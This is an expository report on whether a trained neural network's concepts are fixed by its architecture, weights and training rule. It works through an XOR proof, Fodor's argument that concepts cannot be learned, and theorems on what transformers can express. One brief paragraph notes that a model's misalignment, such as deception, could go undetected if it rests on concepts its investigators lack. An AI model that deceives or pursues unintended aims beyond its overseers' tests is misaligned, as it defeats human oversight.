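# Whether a Trained Neural Network's Concepts Are Limited by What Is Built In

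## What a hypothesis space is and what is built into a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a code for each word of a sentence, and produces other numbers, such as a score for "cat" or a probability for every possible next word. Engineers choose the general form of the function, and a training procedure sets the weights using examples.

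Every learner of this kind starts with something it did not learn. This report asks whether what is built in determines which concepts the trained network can ever have. A concept here is a representation that picks out a property or a kind and can be used in further thought or computation. Philosophers have long argued over the same question about people. Nativists hold that minds begin with a good deal of specific knowledge or machinery, and empiricists hold that experience supplies most of it. Long's *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* (2024) observes that this dispute, which used to concern humans and animals, now also arises when people build artificial systems.

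### How a network computes and learns

A neural network is made of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and an adjustable number called the offset, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the units' outputs for a given input are called the network's activations. After training, the weights no longer change, but the activations still vary with the input.

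Training usually means gradient descent, which runs examples through the network and measures the error of the output. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these steps many times.

### What is there before the data

Four things are set before a neural network is trained. The architecture specifies the number of units, their arrangement in layers and the connections between them. The starting weights are usually random numbers. The training rule specifies how to measure error, how to change the weights in response and how large each step should be. The input format determines what information the network receives, since the same object can be presented as a picture or as a short list of its features.

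All four are sources of *inductive bias*, which Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, define as the factors other than the data that influence the solutions a network discovers. In practice, these factors make a learner favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Convolution is the standard example. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, so weights that detect edges in one corner also detect them in the others. Marcus, who argues for building in more such assumptions in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), calls this one "massively valuable".

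A learner must prefer some functions over others to generalize to new cases at all, so nobody can avoid the issue by building a network with no inductive bias. Goyal and Bengio's *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) summarises the no-free-lunch theorem this way. The theorem also implies that any learner will generalize better on some kinds of data and worse on others.

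Whatever is in place before training begins can be called innate to the network. Philosophers still disagree about whether any general account of "innate" is satisfactory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, but this plain meaning is enough for a network. The comparison with a newborn child, however, fails in several ways.

One difference between brains and neural networks is where their built-in structure comes from. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) contrasts the brain, which evolution has pre-wired by birth, with neural networks, whose biases engineers have traditionally crafted by hand. Marcus points out that more than 90% of the human genome is active in the development of the brain and gives it detailed initial structure, though the genome holds too little information to place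 every neuron. A network's random starting weights do not come from any comparable process.

What is built into a child also unfolds over time. *Biological Blueprints for Next Generation AI Systems* (2019) counts the body as built in, along with a timetable of developmental milestones that varies little within the species and profoundly changes the brain's architecture. A network's architecture normally stays the same throughout training.

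The comparison also requires choosing a point that counts as birth, and a language model has several candidates. Developers first train the model to predict text and then train it further on other things. The second stage starts with the weights produced by the first, so a concept learned in the first stage can be built in relative to the second. Saying that a concept is "built in" therefore means little without specifying the stage.

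### A unit that cannot compute XOR

A network with a single unit can illustrate a built-in limit. The unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, and 0 otherwise, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights and b is its offset. There are four possible input pairs, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions (the Boolean functions of two variables).

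The unit can compute 14 of them. With both weights at zero, an offset of 1 or −1 gives the two constant functions. Four more functions copy one input or give its opposite. For example, weights (1, 0) with offset −0.5 copy x₁. Weights (1, 1) with offset −1.5 give AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Changing the signs of the weights and adjusting the offset moves that single 1 to any of the other three input pairs. Reversing the signs of the weights and the offset turns each of these four functions into its opposite, such as OR, which is 1 on exactly three input pairs.

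That leaves XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and its negation. Suppose some weights did compute XOR. Then four things would have to hold:

- on input (0, 0) the output is 0, so b ≤ 0
- on input (1, 0) the output is 1, so w₁ + b > 0
- on input (0, 1) the output is 1, so w₂ + b > 0
- on input (1, 1) the output is 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the top and bottom lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These cannot both be true, so no such weights exist. For the negation of XOR, all four inequalities reverse and the same contradiction follows. More data would not help, because training only changes the weights, and the proof covers every possible choice of weights.

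Now suppose we add a hidden layer of two units before the output unit. Unit h₁ computes OR, unit h₂ computes AND, and the output unit gives 1 if h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 > 0.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ (OR) | h₂ (AND) | Output (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reversing the signs in the output unit gives the negation of XOR. h₁ can compute any of the other 14 functions, and the output unit can copy h₁. So all 16 functions are available, but only after a change of architecture.

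### Four senses of "hypothesis space"

A learner's hypothesis space is the set of input-output functions it could end up with. This definition is ambiguous because "could" has at least four readings.

A function is *expressible* if the architecture computes it under some setting of its weights. XOR is expressible by the network with a hidden layer but not by the single unit. In this sense, an architecture's hypothesis space is fixed. Rule and Piantadosi (2025) make this point in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* while setting out the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that learning never adds a new concept. They explain that the possible values of the weights are there from the start, and that changing the weights does not change what a network can learn by setting them.

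A function is *reachable* if the actual training procedure finds it with a feasible amount of data and computing time. An expressible function can be unreachable, as XOR shows. Gradient descent needs smooth units, so suppose the hidden units use an S-shaped curve through zero (the hyperbolic tangent) instead of the hard step, the output unit passes on its sum directly, and error is measured by squared distance from the right answer. The network can still express XOR. But suppose training starts with every weight and offset at zero. The hidden units output 0 on every input, so a small change in the output weights doesn't affect the error. The output weights are also 0, so a small change in the hidden weights doesn't affect it either. Only the output offset changes. It settles at 0.5, the average of the four correct answers, and stays there however long training runs. Random starting weights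 avoid this problem, which is one reason engineers use them.

The same gap appears in realistic architectures. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to produce sequences in which two numbers alternate, such as "5 42 5 42". Networks with random starting weights scored an average of 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1 after five weight updates on 100 examples each. Networks whose starting weights had been tuned by meta-learning, a procedure that adjusts those weights to make later learning faster, scored 1.00 after a single update. Both groups had the same architecture, so they could express the same functions. The randomly started networks also reached 1.0 when they were trained until their performance stopped improving, so whether a function counts as reachable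 depends on how much training is allowed.

Starting weights that are good for some tasks can be bad for others. Bencomo and colleagues used meta-training to tune the starting weights of 430 networks of four architectures. On a test with 20 unfamiliar handwritten characters and five examples of each, transformers with random starting weights got 12% right after 200 updates, compared with 74% for convolutional networks. Tuned starting weights removed most of this gap, raising the scores to 90% and 95%. In another task, each function returned the remainder after dividing by a number m, and the networks had to infer m from noisy samples. Starting weights tuned on values of m from 1 to 20 failed badly on values from 21 to 40, for every architecture. For one type of recurrent network, which reads its input step by step, tuning made the results on unfamiliar functions worse than a random start did,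 with an average squared error of 113 instead of 38 after a single update.

A function is *favoured* if the learner prefers it to others that fit the same data. Suppose the training data contain only the first three rows of the XOR table, leaving out (1, 1). OR and XOR both fit these rows perfectly. The single unit must output 1 for (1, 1), because OR is the only fitting function it can express. The network with a hidden layer can express both, so its output depends on its inductive bias.

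Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses "restriction bias" for limits like the single unit's and "soft inductive bias" for a preference that rules nothing out. His running example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of x. When fitted to points on a straight line, the polynomial comes out straight, even though countless wiggly curves also pass through all the points, but it can still curve when the points require it. Soft preferences can be surprisingly strong. Wilson cites a finding that transformers trained on images sometimes treat a shifted object more consistently than convolutional networks do, although convolution is designed to provide that consistency.

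For large networks, the soft preferences may well matter more than the hard limits. Some linguists have objected that every learner, however flexible, has a fixed class of computable hypotheses. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, accept this as trivially true but reply that the hard limits of a large network's hypothesis space explain less about how it learns than the soft constraints inside that space. Their reply would be wrong for the single unit, where the hard limit determines which concepts it can learn.

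Expressible, reachable and favoured all describe input-output functions. A trained model *possesses* a concept if it represents the concept in a form that its later computation uses, so two models can compute the same function but possess different concepts. For example, two networks could each take three binary inputs and output 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The first computes the XOR of x₁ and x₂, then the XOR of that result and x₃. The second has three hidden units that switch on when at least one, at least two and all three inputs are 1, respectively, and it outputs 1 if the first unit minus the second plus the third exceeds 0.5. Only the first network possesses the XOR of x₁ and x₂. The second network's hidden activations are the same for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), even though the XOR of x₁ and x₂ differs between them, so it can't be recovered from those activations.

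To have a concept, a network must also use the relevant information, not just contain it. In the XOR network above, setting the output unit's weight on h₂ to zero changes the output to OR. AND can still be read from h₂, which switches on exactly when both inputs are 1, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Showing that a trained network uses such information is harder. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) found networks consistent with many predictions of Fodor's theory of concepts, but found no causal connection between their representations of simple concepts and their representations of the concepts composed from them. The study leaves open whether the networks lack this connection or the tools for examining them failed to detect it.

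Whether a network's hypothesis space is fixed depends on whether the term means the functions the network can express or the functions it can reach through training. The network with a hidden layer can express the same 16 functions whatever its starting weights, but if those weights are all zero, training can reach only the constant functions. A commenter on the linguistics blog post *Fodor on Concepts* (2013) pointed out that if an innate hypothesis space is just whatever a brain can represent, then calling the concept of a carburettor innate means only that a human brain can represent it and a cat's cannot, which is hardly controversial. A substantive claim about innateness has to concern something narrower than what a brain can represent.

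### The model's concepts and the investigator's

Which concepts a model can have is a separate question from which concepts its investigators can have of it. A model might have a concept that nobody studying it has, and investigators might look for a concept that the model lacks.

Tenenbaum and McCoy had a mild version of this problem. Their method tests whether a network's weights are organised in a way that the researchers described beforehand, so a failed test cannot show that the weights lack organisation. For one family of sequences, recurrent networks scored poorly on average under the original description of the task. Five of the ten networks then scored about 0.9 under a different description. Two fitted none of the descriptions tried, and nobody knows whether they had no such structure or one that nobody thought of.

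Futrell and Mahowald argue that anyone who wants to explain how a model handles language must use the constructs of linguistic theory "or else reinvent them". They also report a more pessimistic view among AI researchers, that a very large model may be too complex for any explanation a human could understand. The toy networks here don't help decide between these views, because people already have the concept of XOR.

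The difference matters for detecting misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Investigators look for misalignment using concepts they already have, such as deception. If a model's behaviour depends on a concept they lack, their tests may miss the misalignment.

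## The argument that no new concept can be learned, and the replies

Jerry Fodor argued first that some concepts cannot be learned, and eventually that none can. Most philosophers and psychologists reject his conclusion, but they disagree about which premise is false. The argument does not depend on the learner having a brain, so it applies to neural networks as well as people.

Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals, so DOG is the concept of a dog.

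### Three versions of the argument

Fodor used "learning" narrowly. A blow to the head or future brain surgery might leave a person with a new concept, but he did not count either as learning, because neither gives the person evidence about what the concept applies to. The only process he could think of that uses such evidence is hypothesis testing, in which a learner guesses a rule and checks it against examples.

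Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, describe the kind of experiment Fodor had in mind. An experimenter shows a woman a series of cards and asks which ones are "flurg". She guesses, the experimenter tells her whether she was right, and after enough cards she sorts them all correctly. Suppose the flurg cards are the green ones. At some point she must have considered that hypothesis, which she could not have done without the concept GREEN. So she has learned what a new word means, but she has not gained a concept. Fodor calls this belief fixation, because she has settled which of her existing concepts fits the evidence.

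The version in *The Language of Thought* (1975) generalises from such cases:

1. To learn a concept is to frame hypotheses about what it applies to and test them.
2. A learner can frame a hypothesis only in concepts she already has.
3. No combination of her other concepts expresses a primitive concept.
4. So if she lacks a primitive concept, she cannot frame the hypothesis that would teach it to her.
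5. So nobody learns a primitive concept, and learning never increases what a mind can express.

Rule and Piantadosi compare this to a programming language. No program written in Python can extend what Python is able to express.

The 1975 version leaves room for learning a complex concept, such as BIG RED BARN, by putting it together from simpler ones. In 1981 Fodor argued that few concepts are like that:

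1. Nobody learns a primitive concept.
2. A concept that nobody learns is innate. Either it is available at birth or some experience triggers it, which means switching on something that was already there.
3. Nearly every concept with a word of its own is primitive.
4. So nearly every concept with a word of its own is innate.

The third premise is empirical, and Fodor supported it by showing how definitions fail. "To paint" can't just mean "to cover with paint", because an exploding paint factory covers the bystanders with paint and doesn't paint them. Requiring that a person do the covering isn't enough, since someone who kicks a bucket of paint over her shoes hasn't painted them. Requiring that the person intend it isn't enough either. Michelangelo intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. Even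 requiring that covering the thing be the person's main intention fails, because Michelangelo had that intention whenever he dipped his brush in paint, and he wasn't painting the brush.

Fodor also rejected the idea that a concept is a prototype, a summary of what typical members are like, because prototypes don't combine as concepts do. For example, a typical pet fish is a goldfish, which resembles neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. He therefore accepted that even CARBURETTOR is innate, although he wrote at the end of the 1981 paper, "I am not convinced myself." Laurence and Margolis estimate from the size of an adult's vocabulary that an ordinary adult would have 60,000 or more innate concepts on this view.

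By 2008, in *LOT 2*, he had decided that the premise about definitions was unnecessary:

1. To learn a concept by testing hypotheses, a learner must test one that correctly describes what the concept applies to.
2. To test it, she must think of things as falling under that description.
3. Anyone who can think of things in that way already has the concept.
4. So nobody gains a concept by testing hypotheses, even a complex one such as GREEN OR TRIANGULAR.
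5. No other process counts as learning.
6. So nobody learns any concept.

Fodor no longer inferred that concepts are innate. He suggested that people learn a stereotype of, say, doorknobs, and that the brain then produces the concept DOORKNOB by a biological process that psychology cannot explain.

### Weight settings as hypotheses

Rule and Piantadosi's point that a neural network's possible weight settings exist before training is another form of the same argument. Each setting counts as a hypothesis about how to get from inputs to outputs, and training only chooses among them, which in Fodor's terms is belief fixation. The XOR network with a hidden layer, for example, has six weights and three offsets, so gradient descent moves from one combination of nine numbers to another.

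The comparison holds for what a network can express, but it fails at the second premise of the 1975 version. A person who considers whether the flurg cards are green uses the concept GREEN to do it. The network's weight setting is nine numbers, which are not made of concepts, and gradient descent adjusts a single setting without considering the alternatives. Nothing in the network need represent XOR before training reaches a setting that computes it. The fixed range of possible weight settings therefore shows that XOR was expressible from the start, but not that the untrained network had the concept.

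Alan Turing considered a similar puzzle in 1950, as Rule and Piantadosi point out. A machine's rules must describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so seemingly they can never change and the machine can never learn. Turing answered that learning changes rules of a lesser kind, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". In a neural network, the architecture and the training rule stay the same while the weights change.

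### Whether learning must test hypotheses

The quickest replies to Fodor dismiss his conclusion. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have given anyone the concept of a carburettor, because it could not have foreseen carburettors. Laurence and Margolis think this is a poor answer because it gives a reason to disbelieve the conclusion without finding the mistake in Fodor's argument.

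The 2008 version is the easiest to fault, since it rules out learning even complex concepts. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, imagine a dancer who has missed the class on a complicated Scottish country dance. She watches the others, tries to describe the sequence of moves to herself, and watches again to correct her mistakes. Eventually, only one move is missing from her description. She watches once more, sees what she left out, and only then forms the concept of the whole sequence. All her evidence came before she had the concept, so she could weigh it without the concept. When Fodor assumes that testing requires the finished concept, he considers only the last moment of this process.

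Some learning involves no hypotheses. Someone who already has the concepts BLACK and SWAN acquires BLACK SWAN on first seeing a black swan, and Margolis and Laurence see no reason to suppose she tested a hypothesis. In *The origins of concepts*, Weiskopf proposes a broader definition, in which learning is a psychological process that responds appropriately to the environment, lasts, and improves how the learner performs some task. This definition excludes the blow to the head but includes getting better at recognising a shape. It also includes network training, provided "psychological" covers such a statistical procedure.

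However, these examples do not refute Fodor's original claim, because the dancer already had concepts for the individual moves and the birdwatcher already had BLACK and SWAN. The remaining question is whether anyone can learn a primitive concept.

### How children learn number

The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children do this when they learn to count. In Rule and Piantadosi's summary, children start out able to represent small sets of objects, and they have memorised a list of words ("one, two, three") that at first means nothing to them. They then notice that going to the next word in the list is like adding one more object to a set. By extending this parallel along the list, they reach numbers that none of their innate representations could express. Carey calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

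The philosopher Georges Rey replies that the child must already have been able to express those numbers, or she could not have drawn the analogy. He says Carey has shown how a child's "functioning psychological expressive power" grows, but not how her "semantic expressive power" could. Rule and Piantadosi partly agree. They say that whether the child gains anything new depends on which analogies she could draw to begin with, and that Carey doesn't specify these. In related computer models of learning to count, a built-in formal language defines all the possible results.

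Carey answers that Rey has emptied the word "possess" of meaning. If a child possesses every concept she could ever develop, then even the most extreme opponent of innate ideas must agree that the child possesses all her concepts at birth.

Rey and Carey disagree less than they seem to, because Rey is talking about which concepts are expressible and Carey about which ones a child possesses. A child might be able to express the number seven, given the right development, long before anything in her mind stands for it. The two still disagree about whether a child's endowment is enough to express the numbers. Watching children count would not settle this, because a child who already had unused expressive power and a child who gained some could count in the same way.

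### A new concept that is not made from old ones

Laurence and Margolis accept that abandoning hypothesis testing does not by itself defeat Fodor's argument. In their restatement, which does not rely on hypothesis testing, people either construct their concepts from primitives or have them innately, and since most concepts expressed by single words have no parts, those concepts must be innate. A reply therefore has to describe a third way of getting a concept.

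They find one in Fodor's own theory of meaning. On this theory, a mental symbol means *dog* because dogs cause a person to use it, and any other cause depends on that link. A cat on a dark night might also cause someone to think DOG, but only because dogs do, and not the other way round. The person's beliefs about dogs matter only because they help keep the symbol connected to dogs, and they are not part of the concept's meaning. Laurence and Margolis call whatever maintains this connection a sustaining mechanism.

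A child could build such a mechanism from experience. When she meets her first dog, she creates a new mental symbol and stores information with it, first the dog's shape and later how it moves and sounds. She also assumes that dogs share some hidden nature, so she stops applying the symbol to a realistic toy once she learns it is a toy. After a while, dogs reliably cause her to use the symbol, and toys do so only when she mistakes them for dogs. According to Fodor's theory, she now has the concept DOG. The concept is primitive, since shape and sound are not parts of its meaning, and it isn't innate, since her mind had no symbol for dogs before she met one.

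Laurence and Margolis cite experiments showing that young children have the biases this story needs. Barbara Landau and her colleagues showed children an unfamiliar object and called it "a dax". Three-year-olds accepted new objects of the same shape as daxes 95% of the time, and objects of a different shape 60% of the time. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds to imagine a dog with its insides removed, and then with its fur removed. The children were more likely to say that it had stopped being a dog, or could no longer do what dogs do, when it lost its insides than when it lost its fur.

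The experiments support the components of the account more than its conclusion. None of them shows a child gaining a primitive concept, and whether a child has gained one depends on a theory of meaning that Laurence and Margolis themselves say faces serious difficulties. If the account is right, however, children acquire concepts they did not have before. The account also gives built-in structure a different role from the one Fodor gave it. Children start with some ways of grouping things *favoured* over others, and this preference helps them learn thousands of concepts without containing any of them.

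### Representations built from units that represent nothing

The child in this account still uses representations she already has, of shapes and sounds, to form the new one. In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea uses evidence from neural networks to argue that a learner can form a new representation without using existing ones.

Fodor had a separate objection to neural networks as models of the mind. Their supporters said that a network spreads each representation over many units, and Fodor asked what the units are. If they are just neurons, then the claim is about biological hardware, and psychologists learn nothing from it about thinking. If each unit is a small representation, then the network builds new representations from old ones, and the 1975 argument applies.

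Shea replies that the units can carry information without representing anything. A unit carries information about a property if its activation makes the property more or less probable. Even a unit with random weights carries information about countless properties of its input. Nearly everyone agrees that representation requires something more. As an example, Shea describes a network that classified colours. Its designers measured the light reflected from a colour sample at 12 wavelengths and wrote each measurement as eight binary digits, which gave 96 inputs. Each group of eight digits stands for something about the colour, but a single digit doesn't.

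His main example is NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in the 1980s to convert written English into speech sounds. They trained it by correcting the sounds it produced at its output layer. The hidden layer started with arbitrary weights, and its activations formed no relevant groups. After training, they formed two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants. This separation emerged as a useful step towards producing the right sound.

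NETtalk acquired its representation of vowels through a training procedure that changed each weight according to how the activations of individual units correlated with one another and with the errors. The network never inferred anything about vowels from something it already represented. It did represent strings of letters at its input, but it didn't define a vowel as a certain kind of string. The letters helped cause the new representation but were not part of its meaning. Shea says that Fodor assumed without argument that psychology can explain the origin of a representation only through the contents of earlier ones, and that NETtalk is a counterexample.

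Fodor could say that training merely triggered the representation. But a trigger can be unrelated to what it triggers, and Shea points out that in learning, the experience and the resulting representation are connected. He compares a baby who learns to recognise a man called John. She has to see John because she learns the statistical regularities of his face. If seeing John only triggered her representation of him, it would be a coincidence that the trigger was John. In the same way, NETtalk separated vowels from consonants because the sounds it had to produce differ in that respect.

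This reply bears most directly on trained networks. It concerns which concepts a network possesses and doesn't change which functions the network can express, since the weights that separate vowels from consonants were among NETtalk's possible settings from the start. There are two reasons for caution. Shea says the later layer uses the distinction between vowels and consonants, but he infers this from how the network works and doesn't cite an experiment that altered the hidden activations to see whether the sounds changed. He also distinguishes concepts, which are components of complete thoughts, from simpler representations, and he expects many networks to have only the simpler kind. A defender of Fodor could therefore grant that NETtalk gained a representation of vowels but deny that it gained the concept VOWEL. Shea thinks this would not help, because Fodor's reasoning, if it worked,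 would rule out learning either one.

### Minds that can already express everything

Carey looks for a case in which learning increases expressive power, whereas Rule and Piantadosi think people have none left to gain, because human minds appear to be Turing-universal. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed list of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. A universal one can imitate every other, so it can carry out any computation. Rule and Piantadosi take people's ability to learn to use and reason about universal systems as evidence that people are universal too. If concepts are computations, a universal mind can already express every possible concept. Thoughts about foxes are then possible before a person gains the concept FOX, contrary to what Fodor supposed, so "learning a concept" must mean something other than making such thoughts possible.

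This reply accepts Fodor's claim about expressive power but denies that it has anything to do with learning. It also depends on unlimited memory and time, which a neural network of fixed size doesn't have. Fodor's picture is accurate for networks as small as a single unit, which can't express XOR without a hidden layer. Whether a transformer counts as universal depends on how much memory and how many steps it is allowed.

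Universality also gives Rule and Piantadosi a reply to the 1981 version. Rule 110, a system in which a row of black and white squares changes according to eight simple rules, is universal. If DACHSHUND is a computation, then some pattern of squares expresses it, even if no combination of other concepts does. Similarly, a text file consists of bits, not smaller text files. So Fodor may be right that almost no concepts have definitions, but they could still have parts from which a learner could assemble them. PAINT may be hard to define in English because English has no words for its parts.

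Describing a concept in this way does not prove that people's minds assemble it in this way, and Rule and Piantadosi claim only that they very likely do. They also concede that the reply doesn't answer the 2008 version of the argument, which applies to complex concepts too. A trained network, by contrast, certainly has such parts. The XOR network computes its answer from weights, sums and activations, and none of its individual weights is a concept.

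### A mind that can combine five symbols

Real minds have limited memory, and Rule and Piantadosi argue that this makes a strong kind of concept learning possible. They imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time, so it cannot express a concept that needs six. Suppose the mind can treat a combination it has already formed as a single chunk and give it a new symbol. If it names two chunks of three primitives each, it can combine their names to express a six-primitive concept that it could not express before.

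Suppose, for example, that there are just two primitives, 0 and 1, and that concepts are sequences of them. There are 2⁶ = 64 sequences of length six, and at first the mind can express none of them because it is limited to five symbols. Then it names the chunks 000 and 111. Any of the 64 sequences that contains one of these chunks now takes at most four symbols, one for the chunk and three for the remaining digits. The mind can therefore express 38 of the 64. It cannot express the other 26, such as 010101, until it forms other chunks, because they have no run of three equal digits. It can also express some much longer sequences, since five chunk names in a row stand for 15 digits. Chunks can contain other chunks, so the maximum length can keep increasing as the mind forms new ones.

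In this case, learning changes what the mind can express, at least at a given moment. Fodor knew about such cases and set them aside because he was asking what a mind with unlimited resources could express. He could also say that the five-symbol mind had the ability to form chunks from the start, so everything it could ever express by chunking was fixed in advance. That is true, but it again makes the hypothesis space so wide that we can infer little about the learner from it. The space includes 010101 even while the mind cannot express it, and whether the mind ever can depends on which chunks its experience leads it to form.

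Chunking has no exact counterpart in ordinary network training, which does not add units. Training can reorganise the hidden units so that a later layer reuses what an earlier one computed, but the set of functions the architecture can express does not change. As a closer parallel, Shea mentions that some researchers have built networks that add hidden units as they learn. The functions those networks can express depend partly on the data.

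### Possession as a matter of degree

Fodor assumed that at any given time a person either has a concept or does not. Rule and Piantadosi propose to measure how far she has it. Let T(c) be the total amount of information, in bits, that it takes to specify the concept c. Let R(c) be the amount that the learner has to extract from her environment before she can represent c. Then:

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

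If a learner ends up with more than she took in, she must have supplied the difference herself. Similarly, if someone picks 4 avocados and then has 10, she must have had 6 already.

Rule and Piantadosi illustrate the measure with the text of *The Hobbit*, which has about 587,000 bits of information, and four imaginary word processors. All four are equally expressive, because each has a full keyboard that can type any text, but three also have unlabelled buttons that insert parts of the book. Producing the book with the 19 chapter buttons requires pressing them in the right order, and picking one order out of 19! takes about 57 bits. For the word processor with a button for each of about 4,850 sentences, they report 36,316 bits, but this is the natural logarithm of 4,850!, and the figure in bits is about 52,393. This word processor therefore has 91% of the book's information, not the 94% they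 report.

| Word processor | Bits the user must supply, R | Bits already in the program, T − R | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 | about 0 | about 0% |
| One button per sentence | 52,393 | 534,607 | 91% |
| One button per chapter | 57 | 586,943 | 99.99% |
| One button for the book | almost 0 | almost 587,000 | almost 100% |

In the XOR example, specifying one of the 16 functions takes 4 bits, one for each row of the table. A learner with no preferences must see all four rows to settle on XOR, so its degree of possession is 4 − 4 = 0. If a learner favours XOR whenever the first three rows fit, it needs only 3 bits from the data and supplies the other bit itself. For the single unit, R is infinite, so the degree of possession is minus infinity. Rule and Piantadosi call such a concept "anti-possessed". They suspect that people have a milder form of this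 problem with relativity, because a built-in tendency to think of space and time in Newton's way makes the theory harder to learn than its content alone would make it.

The measure challenges Fodor's distinction between learning a concept and fixing a belief. Suppose a learner assigns a hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,024. Picking it out takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If evidence raises the probability to 1 in 2, picking it out takes only 1 bit. The list of hypotheses hasn't changed, so Fodor would say the learner has gained only a belief, but by this measure she has gained 9 bits of the concept. Rule and Piantadosi conclude that concept learning happens all the time.

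Fodor could fairly object that they have changed the subject, since he never denied that a learner's probabilities change. Their measure also differs from possession in the sense used for NETtalk. A program with the whole of *The Hobbit* in its memory scores almost 100% even if no other part of the program ever uses the text. The measure best tracks which functions a learner favours. It only partly tracks which functions are reachable, because it counts information and not computing time, so a concept that the data fully determine could still take too long to find. It is also hard to apply to a real learner, because the value of T depends somewhat on the language used to describe the concept, and nobody knows how to write down the full content of CARBURETTOR.

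### What is left of Fodor's conclusion

Fodor was right that learning does not enlarge the set of functions a network can express if its architecture stays the same. This limit matters for a network as small as the single unit. For a large network the claim is weak, because the set includes an enormous number of functions that the network will never compute. Fodor was wrong to conclude from this that the learner already has the concepts. NETtalk's hidden layer had groups for vowels and consonants only after training.

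Fodor was also right that learning cannot begin from nothing. The child in Laurence and Margolis's account needs a bias towards shape before she can learn DOG, and NETtalk needed an architecture, starting weights and a training rule. Fodor's last proposal comes close to this view. He suggested that the brain might have attractors, states it tends to settle into, and that a learned stereotype becomes a concept when it falls near one of them. The attractors would be innate at first, though experience might later reshape them. Margolis and Laurence consider the proposal unworkable, and Fodor gave almost no detail about how it would work. But it concerns which concepts a learner tends to acquire and which it can hardly reach, so unlike his earlier arguments, it would have to be tested on particular brains or networks.

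## Theorems on what networks can express and what training can reach

A proof can cover every possible setting of a network's weights, or every possible source of training data, which no experiment can do. But most proofs concern simplified networks, and many describe only what happens as the input grows without limit.

### Universal approximation

The best-known result is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved around 1989. For any continuous function, any closed and bounded region of inputs, and any positive tolerance, some network with one hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region. This holds for every continuous function that the hidden units might apply to their sums, except polynomials.

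The case of a single input shows why. A common hidden unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Its graph is a line with one bend. Adding ten of these units gives a line with up to ten bends, and the weights and offsets determine where they are. With bends at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the line has ten straight pieces of equal width between 0 and 1. These can approximate x² to within 0.0025, and a hundred pieces can approximate it to within 0.000025.

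The theorem puts no limit on the number of hidden units. Ten pieces are enough for one input, but dividing a region with ten inputs equally finely gives 10¹⁰ cells. The network's size can also depend on the function and the tolerance, so the theorem does not imply that any one network can approximate every function. A single unit cannot compute XOR, but this does not contradict the theorem, because under the theorem a hidden layer can be added.

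The theorem also does not cover training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes approximation theory as the study of what networks can represent before anyone considers training. So the theorem refutes the claim that some continuous functions are beyond all neural networks, but it does not establish what a particular network can express or learn.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

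There are more specific results for transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to each list a weighted average of information from other tokens, and a small network then transforms each list separately. The number of layers is fixed however long the text is, so a longer text adds more computation in parallel but no more sequential steps.

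Theorists compare this with a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates that each compute one logical operation. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the results. Two classes of problem matter most:

- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length and the number of steps in a row stays constant.
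- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit. Averaging over many tokens requires majority gates. The whole circuit has constant depth because the number of layers is constant.

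The limit depends on the assumed precision. Numbering the positions in a text of a million tokens takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If precision stays constant while the text grows, the transformer can no longer average evenly over all the tokens, and the limit falls to AC⁰. This class provably excludes the majority function and parity (whether the number of 1s is odd). *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that a constant-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can express parity.

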